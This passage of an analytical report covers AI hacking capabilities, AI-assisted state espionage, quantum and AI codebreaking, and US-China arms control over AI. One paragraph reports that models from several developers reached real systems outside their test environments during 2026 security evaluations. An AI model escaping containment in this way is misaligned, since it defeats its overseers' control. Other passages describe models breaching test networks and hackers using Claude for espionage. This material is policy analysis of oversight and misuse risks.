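The models tested their own hypotheses and built or repaired the tools they needed, behavior the institute had not seen in its earlier test networks. In April, the institute had reported the first success on a small, weakly defended network, which Claude Mythos Preview completed in three of ten attempts. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in February that the length of hacking task a model could complete reliably had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

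The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public from using the models this way. Safeguards would not constrain a government that stole the model or built its own, but it would usually face defenders.

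Another evaluation used real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model succeeded on 39 percent of hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top "Elite" category. GPT-6 Astra may therefore still be unable to breach the best-protected systems, which are the ones a state would most want to attack in a war.

A low price could benefit defenders as well as attackers. For $168 in usage costs, a company could also have the model attack its own network to find its weaknesses. But the company would still have to repair everything the model finds, while an attacker needs only one way in.

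### More flaws found than fixed

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 software flaws were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploited about 1.4 percent of the flaws, roughly the same share as before.

At a steady share of 1.4 percent, doubling the total number of flaws also doubles the number exploited, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. The number of attacks may not double, because hackers may use one flaw once and another thousands of times. In early November, British officials had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with discoveries, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

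Software makers are repairing flaws faster too. Linux, which runs much of the internet, had more than a thousand flaws in its kernel fixed by its developers in one month. But in some places repairs lag far behind discoveries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the people who maintain the software. Only about 4 percent were therefore marked as fixed, although some reports may be recent and some repairs may not be on the list yet.

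A calculation shows why repair matters so much. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find a share q of them. If the defender fixes a share r of the flaws it finds, the attacker is left with 100 × q × (1 − rq) usable flaws.

| Share each side finds | Usable flaws if the defender fixes all it finds | Usable flaws if it fixes half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
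| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |

If the defender fixes every flaw it finds, better AI on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later, which is the pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe found. If the defender fixes only half of the flaws it finds, better AI keeps helping the attacker. The example assumes that the two sides search independently. If they use similar models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps a defender that fixes them quickly.

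Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks AI favors attackers for now because they can use it more freely. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes a stranger's server, but a hospital can't let an agent experiment with its patient records.

AI companies have tried to give defenders a head start. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had offered vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions, days after it delayed its next model because of that model's hacking ability. Such a head start helps only to the extent that defenders fix vulnerabilities in the few months before open-weight models catch up.

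By late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, but *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that none of the weaknesses involved were new. Attackers were using AI to exploit old mistakes faster and more cheaply, and careful organizations could have prevented those mistakes without AI. A country with well-maintained networks may therefore have an advantage over one whose hospitals and water companies have neglected theirs, even if both countries have the same models.

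### Which assumptions AI changes

AI most challenges Maschmeyer's claim about speed. The better model broke into Zero Energy in less than a day, and an attacker can run many copies at once. But breaking in is only part of an operation. To shut down a particular power station for a week without affecting anything else, an attacker must know how that station works, and no published test shows that AI can learn this quickly without making mistakes.

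AI may make control harder. During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the test, mostly using basic techniques. If their developers couldn't always contain them during a test, an intelligence agency should worry about sending them into a foreign network. The trilemma probably still holds in a weaker form, in which attackers can gain more speed for the same loss of control.

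Buchanan assumed that states have to break into a rival's networks long before they want to attack. If AI lets them gain access within hours, they have less need to maintain hidden access in peacetime, and there would be fewer intrusions to discover. That could reduce tensions, but it would also remove a source of warning, because a government that found no intruder in its power grid could no longer conclude that it was safe from attack that week. Attacks on the best-protected systems would still require preparation, so states would probably keep breaking in early to the networks where discovery is most alarming.

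AI strengthens the case for persistence theory the most. Staying in constant contact with an opponent used to require many skilled people, but AI agents can now do more of this work around the clock. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. The theory gives less guidance on what happens when everyone can maintain this constant contact. Criminals and small states can now rent or download abilities that only a few governments used to have, so the great powers may lose part of their advantage over everyone else even as they do more hacking.

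### Does deterrence stop AI-assisted spying?

The most firmly attributed case of a state using AI in this way dates from September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes hackers who used Claude against about 30 companies and government agencies, with AI doing an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work. A few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Anthropic had "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. This is the company's own assessment, but it could see what the hackers had asked its model to do.

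Such operations continued after they were publicly exposed. In June 2026 the security firm Hunt.io discovered a campaign that used Claude Code and a DeepSeek model to spy on governments in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan, and on financial companies elsewhere. According to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026), the researchers attributed it to "Chinese actors." This is a weaker claim than naming a government, because the hackers could be criminals or contractors.

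A more serious case came to light on December 4, 2026. American officials told the New York Times that they suspected hackers tied to China of using an AI tool called Artex to breach several US agencies, including sensitive networks at the CIA and FBI (AsiaOne, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, 2026). Bosch (2026), in *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies*, adds the Department of Agriculture. The officials' suspicion, shared with a newspaper, carries much less weight than a formal accusation with evidence.

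It is hard to tell who is behind an attack from the use of Artex, because the tool is open-source and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. Hackers also used it in October against the European Commission, disrupting payroll and other staff systems for more than ten days. The Commission had not said who was responsible when Martin (2026) reported the attack a month later in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*.

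In *Dark models*, Lee (2026) argues that AI is making Chinese operations harder to detect and punish. That seems right for open models and public tools, but hackers who use a closed model leave records with its developer. Hackers who use AI can also be careless. Hunt.io identified the campaign it reported from 13 servers that still held the hackers' scripts, their logs and code stolen from victims.

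Deterrence by punishment works only if the attacker expects to lose more than it gains. Suppose Chinese officials value the contents of an American network at 10 and would lose 20 from the worst penalty Washington could credibly threaten. They will hold back only if they think the chance of being identified and punished is above 50 percent. Washington could threaten war, but nobody would believe it would start one over stolen files. Cheap AI also lets hackers attack many more targets, so they can be caught more often and still gain overall.

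These cases support persistence theory's claim that threats do not stop spying. They are weak evidence against deterrence in general, because the United States spies on China too and has never clearly promised to punish ordinary espionage. Neither country has shut down the other's power grid, and fear of retaliation may be part of the reason. They may also not have wanted to, or such an attack may still be too hard to control.

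### What carries over from the theory of arms races

Richardson's idea that states react to each other's capabilities fits cyberspace reasonably well. Chen's warning about American models is one such reaction, and China could respond with better defenses, better hacking models or both. The security dilemma also applies, perhaps more strongly than to ships or missiles, because the same access can be used for spying, defense and sabotage.

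Counting weapons works much less well. A missile built this year will still work next year, but a secret flaw is useful only until someone repairs it. A flaw with a 2 percent chance of being repaired each month has a 78 percent chance of lasting a year, but if AI helps defenders raise the monthly chance to 20 percent, the chance of lasting a year falls to 7 percent. A state with 100 hidden flaws might then have seven left after a year, unless its own AI kept finding new ones. Money is also a poor measure when an attack costs $168.

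In cyberspace, unlike in a race to build battleships, one country's defenses can also shrink both countries' arsenals. American and Chinese companies run a lot of the same software, so an American engineer who repairs a flaw in Linux protects Chinese servers that install the update and takes a weapon away from the NSA.

States have also found it difficult to display strength in cyberspace. A government can parade a missile without making it less useful, but if it proves that it can get into a rival's power grid, the rival will fix the flaw that let it in. AI makes such displays slightly easier, because OpenAI and the AI Security Institute can publish test results that show how well a model hacks without revealing any particular flaw in a real system. Chen evidently took notice of what American models could do. But a good score on a British test network does not prove that a model could shut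 down Shanghai's power grid, so the published results are a vague threat at best.

Short-lived cyberweapons could make a crisis more dangerous. A state that knows of a valuable flaw in its rival's software has a reason to exploit it now if it expects the rival's AI to find and fix it within weeks. That reason is weaker if the state's own AI can soon find another flaw, and a cyberattack would rarely disarm a rival anyway. The temptation would be strongest for a flaw in a military command network, because access there is hardest to replace. The victim is also most likely to mistake spying on such a network for the start of a war.

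## Quantum computing, sensing and the security of secrets

Quantum computers may one day break much of today's encryption. A state that had this ability could copy messages from a cable and read them without hacking into a network. Politicians often group quantum computers with quantum sensors, which measure magnetic fields, gravity and motion very precisely, and quantum communication, which can reveal eavesdropping. The three technologies are at different stages of development and would affect the rivalry between the United States and China in different ways.

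### How a quantum computer would break codes

Most secure internet connections begin with public-key encryption, which lets two computers that share no secret agree on one. RSA, a common system, relies on the difficulty of reversing a multiplication. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers instantly, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Anyone who recovered them could compute the private key. In RSA-2048, a standard size, the product is 2,048 bits long, or 617 digits.

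Quantum computers use qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Measuring the qubits gives only one result, so the machine can't simply try every answer at once and read off the right one. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm makes the wrong results mostly cancel out, as waves can, leaving a repeating pattern that reveals the primes. The algorithm also breaks elliptic-curve encryption, the other common public-key system. Quantum computers are much less of a threat to ciphers such as AES, in which both sides already share a key.

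Physical qubits are so error-prone that engineers must combine many of them to make one reliable qubit. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking an RSA-2048 key would take about 20 million physical qubits. Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025). *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) made the calculation faster. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) considered "cat" qubits, whose design suppresses one of the two main kinds of error.

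| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time to break one RSA-2048 key |
|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, May 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Cat qubits, October 2026 | About 23,000 | 3.14 days |
| *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, November 2026 | 1 million | 2.66 days |

*Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) estimates that a machine using individual atoms as qubits would need about 67,000 of them, or 102,000 for a faster version. Breaking a common elliptic-curve key would take only 19,000 to 26,000.

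These reductions came from better mathematics and designs, and some depend on hardware that does not exist yet. The cat-qubit estimate, for example, assumes that one kind of error never happens. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an anonymous monitoring site, lists 21 as the largest number factored with Shor's algorithm on a real machine.

Google presented a 105-qubit chip in December 2024, and Chinese researchers presented one of the same size within months, which made the United States and China look close in one type of hardware. In the White House's *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026), President Trump ordered officials to pursue a quantum computer for scientific discovery and to keep a "strategic technical advantage." The Chinese government has named quantum technology among the industries it expects to drive future growth.

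### Harvest now, decrypt later

A spy can copy encrypted messages today and keep them until a machine can read them. Governments call this "harvest now, decrypt later." The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality:

X + Y > Z

Some secrets will come out too early if X + Y > Z, where X is how many years the data must stay secret, Y is how many years it will take to change the encryption, and Z is how many years remain until a quantum computer can break the current encryption.

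Suppose that at the end of 2026 a foreign ministry has cables that must stay secret for ten years. It needs four years to change its encryption, and a rival will have a quantum computer that can break the old encryption in 12 years. Because 10 + 4 is more than 12, cables sent under the old encryption in 2029 and 2030 will still be sensitive when the machine arrives at the end of 2038. If it arrives five years earlier, the rival will be able to read every cable it copied from those sent between 2024 and 2030 while they are still sensitive, and the new encryption won't protect the copies it already has.

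The replacement is post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but uses mathematical problems that researchers believe quantum computers can't solve quickly either. NIST, the American standards agency, published its first standards for it in 2024. Trump's other quantum order of June 22 set deadlines for agencies to switch their most sensitive systems outside national security (Federal Register, 2026). *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) lists several of the other deadlines.

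| Who | What has to change | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases | From January 1, 2027 |
| Google | Its own encryption | 2029 |
| Federal agencies | Encryption keys in the most sensitive systems | End of 2030 |
| Federal contractors | Compliance with NIST's standards, under a planned rule | End of 2030 |
| Federal agencies | Digital signatures in the same systems | End of 2031 |

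Digital signatures prove who sent a message or wrote a program. A spy gains little by storing them now, since forging them will be possible only once the spy has a quantum computer. This may be why agencies get an extra year for signatures. China is developing its own post-quantum standards and asked researchers for proposals in 2025.

Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how much data either country is harvesting. The order mentions only the risk that adversaries are collecting American data, but the NSA has the same reasons to store Chinese messages.

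### AI as a codebreaker

In 2026 AI models began to find weaknesses in cryptography that human experts had missed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method that was a candidate to become an American post-quantum standard. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Claude Mythos Preview, working with a researcher who was not an expert in the field, found the attack after about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage costs.

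HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in its lattice would help an attacker, but nobody knew how to find one. One of the AI agents wrongly dismissed the idea before another made it work. The attack cut the number of steps needed to break HAWK-256, the smallest version, from about 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as intended, which removed much of HAWK's appeal. Its designers withdrew it on July 29, according to The Hacker News (2026). Nobody had deployed it, so no secrets were at risk.

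AI also helped people factor larger RSA numbers on ordinary hardware. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored the 862-bit RSA-260 with graphics processors and AI agents (kjfriedo, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*). Sixteen days later, on September 19, an Anthropic researcher used Claude to factor RSA-896, as he announced in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Claude adapted existing factoring software and that the calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That is equivalent to about 1,100 processors running continuously.

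These records came from engineering that made existing factoring methods faster. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that RSA-2048 is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896. On that estimate, a million of the same processors would need about a million years. The older RSA-1024 is more vulnerable. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that DeepMind's agents had found cheaper ways to factor such keys and to forge signatures with them. No published attack can feasibly break keys of 2,048, 3,072 or 4,096 bits.

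There may be better unpublished attacks. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or describe their methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, but they moved the deadline for changing their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

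In November Anthropic shared a quantum attack on the kind of lattice that two of the new standards use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, found that the attack would take vastly more computation than older ones, which are already far beyond practical reach. But the attack means that longer keys would add less protection against quantum computers than people had thought, and the group expects better versions of it. The group recommends continuing the migration and combining methods that rely on different mathematics, so that one discovery can't break everything.

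### Would a hidden breakthrough shift power?

In the usual commitment problem, a declining state attacks because it can see its rival's rise coming. A secret way to break codes would not create this problem. If a rival had one, China would lose secrets, but it would have no reason to attack over a breakthrough it didn't know about. A false alarm could be more dangerous, because leaders who wrongly believed a rival was reading their orders might rush or hide their preparations in a crisis.

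Britain's reading of German Enigma messages in the Second World War shows how valuable a hidden breakthrough can be, but also its limits. The British could not act on everything they learned, or the Germans would have changed their ciphers, and they still needed ships and aircraft to sink the submarines they had located.

The first quantum code-breaker would also be slow. At 2.66 days per key, it could break about 137 RSA-2048 keys a year. That is enough for a few well-chosen targets, such as a key that signs software updates, but not for reading a country's internet traffic, because modern connections create a new key each time. Nuclear forces can also use ciphers that rely on a key both ends already share, and Shor's algorithm doesn't break these. Reading an enemy's diplomatic cables would help a great deal in a negotiation, but it would not remove the enemy's secure second strike.

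Secret leads in cryptography have sometimes lasted for years. British government mathematicians worked out the method behind RSA in 1973, and academics reinvented it four years later. IBM researchers knew in 1974 about a powerful attack on ciphers that outsiders published only around 1990. AI may shorten such leads. Anthropic and OpenAI found the 2026 weaknesses separately, which suggests other developers with similar models could find them too. Chinese models trail by only a few months in hacking, though nobody has published a comparable figure for this kind of mathematics.

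The American government has known about the weaknesses for longer than the public, and it has not revealed whether it used them. But on December 2 it warned everyone to change their encryption sooner, and a state that only wanted to exploit the weaknesses would have kept quiet. The warning was confusing because the NSA described "a significant threat" while three agencies said jointly that they had found no immediate and widespread one. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that after markets reacted, officials and the companies coordinated their statements to calm people. Chinese officials know no more than the public does, so they have reason to wonder what the NSA can already read.

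### Is encryption purely defensive?

Better encryption looks like an exception to the security dilemma. It can't invade or destroy anything, and it costs far less than the machine needed to break it. Of Jervis's four worlds, it seems to belong in the one where defense has the advantage and can be distinguished from offense. The United States publishes its standards, so Chinese companies can use them, and Trump's order directs diplomats to encourage other countries to adopt them.

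A state that can't read its rival's messages loses a source of reassurance as well as of secrets. In the SALT II treaty of 1979, Washington and Moscow agreed not to encrypt data from missile tests when doing so would impede verification. Encryption protects an attacker's plans as well as a defender's.

The timing of each country's move to quantum-resistant encryption also matters. Suppose the United States finishes by 2030, China finishes by 2035, and the United States builds a code-breaking quantum computer in 2032. For three years, Washington could read Chinese messages while its own were safe. Although encryption is defensive, this gap would give the United States an advantage that China had good reason to fear. Both countries would be safer if they finished at about the same time.

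Distrust is another obstacle. In 2013 leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in an American encryption standard, so Beijing has reason to want its own. Encryption is therefore close to an exception when both countries have it and trust the mathematics, but the research behind it is not, because researchers can only test a code's strength by trying to break it.

### Communication that reveals eavesdropping

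Quantum key distribution is a different defense, in which the sender transmits a key as single particles of light, encoding each bit in one of two ways chosen at random. An eavesdropper has to guess which, and a wrong guess disturbs the particle. Someone who intercepts every particle guesses wrong half the time, and half of those mistakes give the receiver the wrong bit, so a quarter of the bits that should match come out wrong. If the two sides compare 20 of these bits, the chance that they find no errors is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent. If they do find errors, they throw the key away.

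This works today, but fiber absorbs the light, and a quantum signal can't be copied and amplified like an ordinary one. Long lines therefore need relay stations, where a spy or a dishonest employee could steal the key. Anyone who cuts or disturbs the line can also block the key.

China has invested more heavily in quantum communication than the United States. It launched the quantum communication satellite Micius in 2016 and opened a line about 2,000 kilometers long between Beijing and Shanghai in 2017. The NSA instead recommends post-quantum cryptography, which needs no special equipment and can also prove who sent a message. The White House ordered more work on quantum networks in June, but the uses it mentions include linking quantum computers and keeping precise time. China's lead in quantum communication would make some of its lines harder to tap, but would not give it a way to read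 American messages.

### Could sensors expose submarines?

Quantum sensors rely on atoms of the same kind responding identically to magnetic fields, gravity and motion. Atomic clocks, the oldest example, already keep time for navigation satellites. Newer sensors could help ships and aircraft navigate when an enemy jams satellite signals, by tracking their motion very precisely or by matching the local magnetic field to a map. The Pentagon has orders to field at least three new types by September 30, 2028. Chinese researchers have published results from sea trials of quantum magnetometers, but these trials do not show what the Chinese navy can do in a war.

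Militaries could also use magnetometers to look for submarines, whose steel hulls slightly distort the Earth's magnetic field. That distortion shrinks with the cube of the distance, so a sensor has to be 1,000 times more sensitive to detect it from ten times as far away. Suppose an aircraft flying at 400 kilometers an hour can detect a submarine 500 meters to either side. It would need 2,500 hours to search a million square kilometers of ocean. With a range of five kilometers it would need 250 hours, and 50 such aircraft would need five hours.

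If sensors reached that range in practice, missile submarines would be in danger, at least in small patrol areas. But waves, the aircraft and natural changes in the Earth's magnetic field produce magnetic noise, and a more sensitive sensor also picks up more of this noise. AI may help distinguish a submarine's signal from it. Navies can respond by reducing the magnetism of their hulls, using decoys or patrolling larger areas. Gravity sensors are even less promising, because a submerged submarine weighs about the same as the water it displaces. Quantum navigation could help submarines hide, because they would not need to come near the surface as often for a satellite signal.

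### Is there a quantum arms race?

The strongest claims about a quantum arms race often rest on weak evidence. In October 2024, news outlets reported that Chinese researchers had broken "military-grade" encryption with a quantum computer. The researchers had only factored a 22-bit number, which a phone can do instantly. A widely repeated estimate puts Chinese public spending on quantum technology at $15 billion, but China has published no budget that confirms it.

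The American and Chinese governments are competing over quantum technology. The White House says other nations are moving quickly to challenge American leadership, and it wants to keep critical quantum technology away from "countries of concern." But no published figures show the two militaries driving each other's quantum programs, as they would in an arms race. China's interest in quantum communication grew after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of NSA spying in 2013, so China was reacting more to American eavesdropping than to American quantum computers.

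Counting qubits would also miss some of the competition. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own migration because of mathematics their researchers found while testing AI models, although no country had built a quantum computer that could break the same codes.

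## Why rivals sometimes agree to limits

The United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties limiting their nuclear missiles while each still aimed thousands of warheads at the other. Since 2024 the American and Chinese governments have made a few agreements about AI, though none limits what either may build. Theories of rivalry differ on when enemies will restrain themselves, so even these modest agreements help test those theories.

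### What each theory expects

Offensive realists expect rivals to agree to few limits. John Mearsheimer argues that international institutions mostly reflect the interests of the strongest states and have little influence of their own. States also worry that a rival that gains more from a deal now may be more dangerous later. Offensive realists would therefore expect the country ahead in AI to refuse limits that would let the other catch up, and the country behind to propose them.

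Defensive realists expect more cooperation where states can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. Because a frontier model can be used for both defense and offense, they would expect agreements to cover particular weapons rather than models.

Institutionalists such as Robert Keohane think rivals can cooperate if they can see each other cheat and expect to deal with each other again. The repeated game described earlier shows why both conditions matter. Mutual restraint was worth 4 a round, and a cheat got 10 in one round and 0 in every round after that. Suppose the other side takes k rounds to notice, and each round is worth a fraction δ of the one before. Restraint is then worth 4/(1 − δ) in total, and cheating is worth 10(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ). A state keeps its promise only if

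δᵏ ≥ 0.6

A rival has reason to keep its promise only if it gives enough weight to future rounds. The minimum weight, δ, rises from 0.6 if the other side notices cheating after one round to about 0.77 after two and about 0.96 after 12. Inspections help by reducing k, the number of rounds before cheating is noticed.

### The dead zone

Inspections also carry a risk, because inspectors see things they were not looking for. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that this risk depends on how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces.

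Warships look different from cargo ships, so inspectors can count them from a distance. Nuclear material for power looks a lot like nuclear material for bombs, but inspectors can check it at a few sites without learning much else. AI's military and civilian uses also look alike, but AI is spreading widely, so inspectors would have to see a great deal that their own government could use in war or business. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control.

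Suppose an arms agreement is worth 4 to each side and a race is worth 0. If an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating exposes secrets worth 1, the agreement is still worth 3. If it exposes secrets worth 6, the agreement is worth −2, and both sides would rather race. A lighter inspection would expose less but miss the cheating.

| | Nuclear power plant | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Location | A large fixed site with specialized equipment | Files that people can copy to any suitable data center |
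| What makes the use military | Diverting fuel or making material for bombs | Often only the data and instructions that users supply |
| What inspectors need | Access to the fuel, cameras, seals and records | Probably the algorithms, the training data and details of how the military uses the model |
| What else they would learn | Little about conventional forces | Military weaknesses and trade secrets |

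Vaynman and Volpe therefore think that an "IAEA for AI", modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would fail. They expect the problem to persist whatever the political conditions. That seems too strong, because revealing a secret to a trusted government is less risky. The comparison also slightly overstates how well nuclear inspections work. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons program that IAEA inspectors failed to discover.

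Governments could avoid part of the dead zone by limiting hardware instead of how models are used. The first American-Soviet arms agreements, in 1972, capped missile launchers instead of warheads, partly because satellites could count silos. Inspectors could similarly check a cap on advanced chips or data center size without reading anyone's algorithms. But unlike missile silos, chips have civilian uses, so capping them would also hold back medicine, software and other fields that use them. The cap would also gradually weaken as algorithms improved.

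### A cartel of states and firms

Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognize instead of trying to limit AI itself. They draw on the history of rockets. In the 1960s, long-range missiles and the rockets that launched satellites looked much the same on the ground. By the 1970s, the superpowers had moved their missiles into hardened silos in remote places, while civilian space agencies kept large liquid-fueled rockets above ground. Governments did this to protect the missiles and to lift heavier loads, but it had the unintended effect of making the two easy to tell apart.

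Without a similar choice, AI will probably blur such differences. A crewless warship needs no cabins or life support, so a crewless cargo ship with hidden missile launchers could pass for an ordinary one.

Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading AI states and companies form a cartel to set common rules. These might require military AI to carry a cryptographic watermark, run on separate hardware and produce explanations of its decisions that auditors could follow. Members would supply military AI only to countries that accepted the rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of nuclear exporters, works this way and denied India sensitive technology until 2008.

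Companies might join an AI agreement for commercial reasons. American chemical companies took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments buy a lot of AI, so they could press companies to join by refusing to buy from those that don't.

The watermark is the weakest part of the plan. It can prove that a system is military, but an unmarked system could be military too. A state that wanted to cheat would use an unmarked commercial model, and its rival could catch it only by inspecting commercial systems, which raises the dead zone problem again. Vaynman and Volpe's best answer is that early rules make later cheating harder. Iran had more trouble hiding its nuclear work because it had already accepted inspections.

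The plan would also conflict with the Pentagon's 30-day rule, because separate hardware and algorithms take time to build.

A cartel needs something that outsiders can't get elsewhere. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group control scarce equipment, but anyone can download a strong Chinese AI model for free. Vaynman and Volpe say AI lacks the chokepoints that would let a single state enforce rules, but this underrates the chip supply chain. A cartel could reward its members with chips, though the United States now uses them against China, whose membership the cartel could hardly do without.

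The closest thing to such a club so far excludes China. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, as part of an American-led alliance called Pax Silica. The declaration covers software, materials and knowledge as well as ports and energy supplies, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *美国与其他九个国家签署保护人工智能技术的宣言* (2026). The signatories included Japan, South Korea, India and Britain, but not Taiwan or the Netherlands. China's foreign ministry responded that no one should form closed, exclusive circles in AI, as Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026) reports. Pax Silica may strengthen the American side, but it does not help the two rivals check on each other.

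Vaynman and Volpe say their proposed cartel would work only if cheating brought a small advantage that could be kept secret only briefly, and if the rules did not expose company secrets. They also assume that the first country to develop AGI would not get a decisive lead. They accept that if it did, the temptation to cheat could prevent any agreement. The cartel is therefore a plan for managing ordinary military competition, and it would be least likely to work in a race for a decisive lead, which is the race people fear most.

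### What carries over from nuclear weapons

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons about AI. It argues that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, because researchers can still learn from a policy that worked for nuclear weapons but would fail for AI.

The most useful lesson probably comes from two attempts to limit nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work the review covers, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was much more successful. By then each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading to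 more countries.

An American proposal to freeze AI at today's level would look to Beijing much like the Baruch Plan. Joint rules to keep dangerous models away from terrorists would be closer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Even these rules would burden China more than the United States, because Chinese companies publish their best models and American companies mostly don't. Boudreaux and colleagues consider a broad agreement unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability in AI would mean.

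Nuclear history also suggests that secrecy may not protect a lead in AI. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build the atomic bomb. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory, rivals in AI would stay close behind. A front-runner that planned to do its safety work just before finishing a powerful system would then have very little time for it.

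Washington's sharing of its nuclear weapon locks with Moscow is a hopeful precedent, but Jeffrey Ding's research on nuclear safety shows its limits. He finds that sharing gets harder as the technology becomes more complex, because practical help requires close cooperation and exposes each side's own systems. Rivals should therefore find it much easier to exchange general advice on how to test AI models than to help each other secure a particular one.

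Other parts of the nuclear analogy fit AI poorly. Governments built nuclear weapons and can give up warheads at no cost to their economies, whereas companies build AI and want to sell it. Hiroshima showed what a nuclear weapon could do, but experts still disagree about how dangerous advanced AI will be. Governments that disagree about the danger will also disagree about what a limit is worth.

### From Lima to Washington

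In the first agreement, reached in Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not rule out AI that detects incoming missiles or suggests targets, so a person could still decide based on a machine's mistake. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He would extend the promise to Britain, France and Russia and work out more detailed controls.

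Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. In July the two governments were planning the first official AI talks of Trump's presidency, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side, according to Asia Times (2026). On September 20 Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip controls.

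Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists a channel for AI incidents and an "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible." In July, a Pentagon official had called contact between them "stronger than it has been in years" (Stars and Stripes, 2026).

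The American account matches this closely, but it uses the term "super intelligence" where the Chinese list uses only "AI." The White House said the leaders had agreed to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). It also called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue," according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

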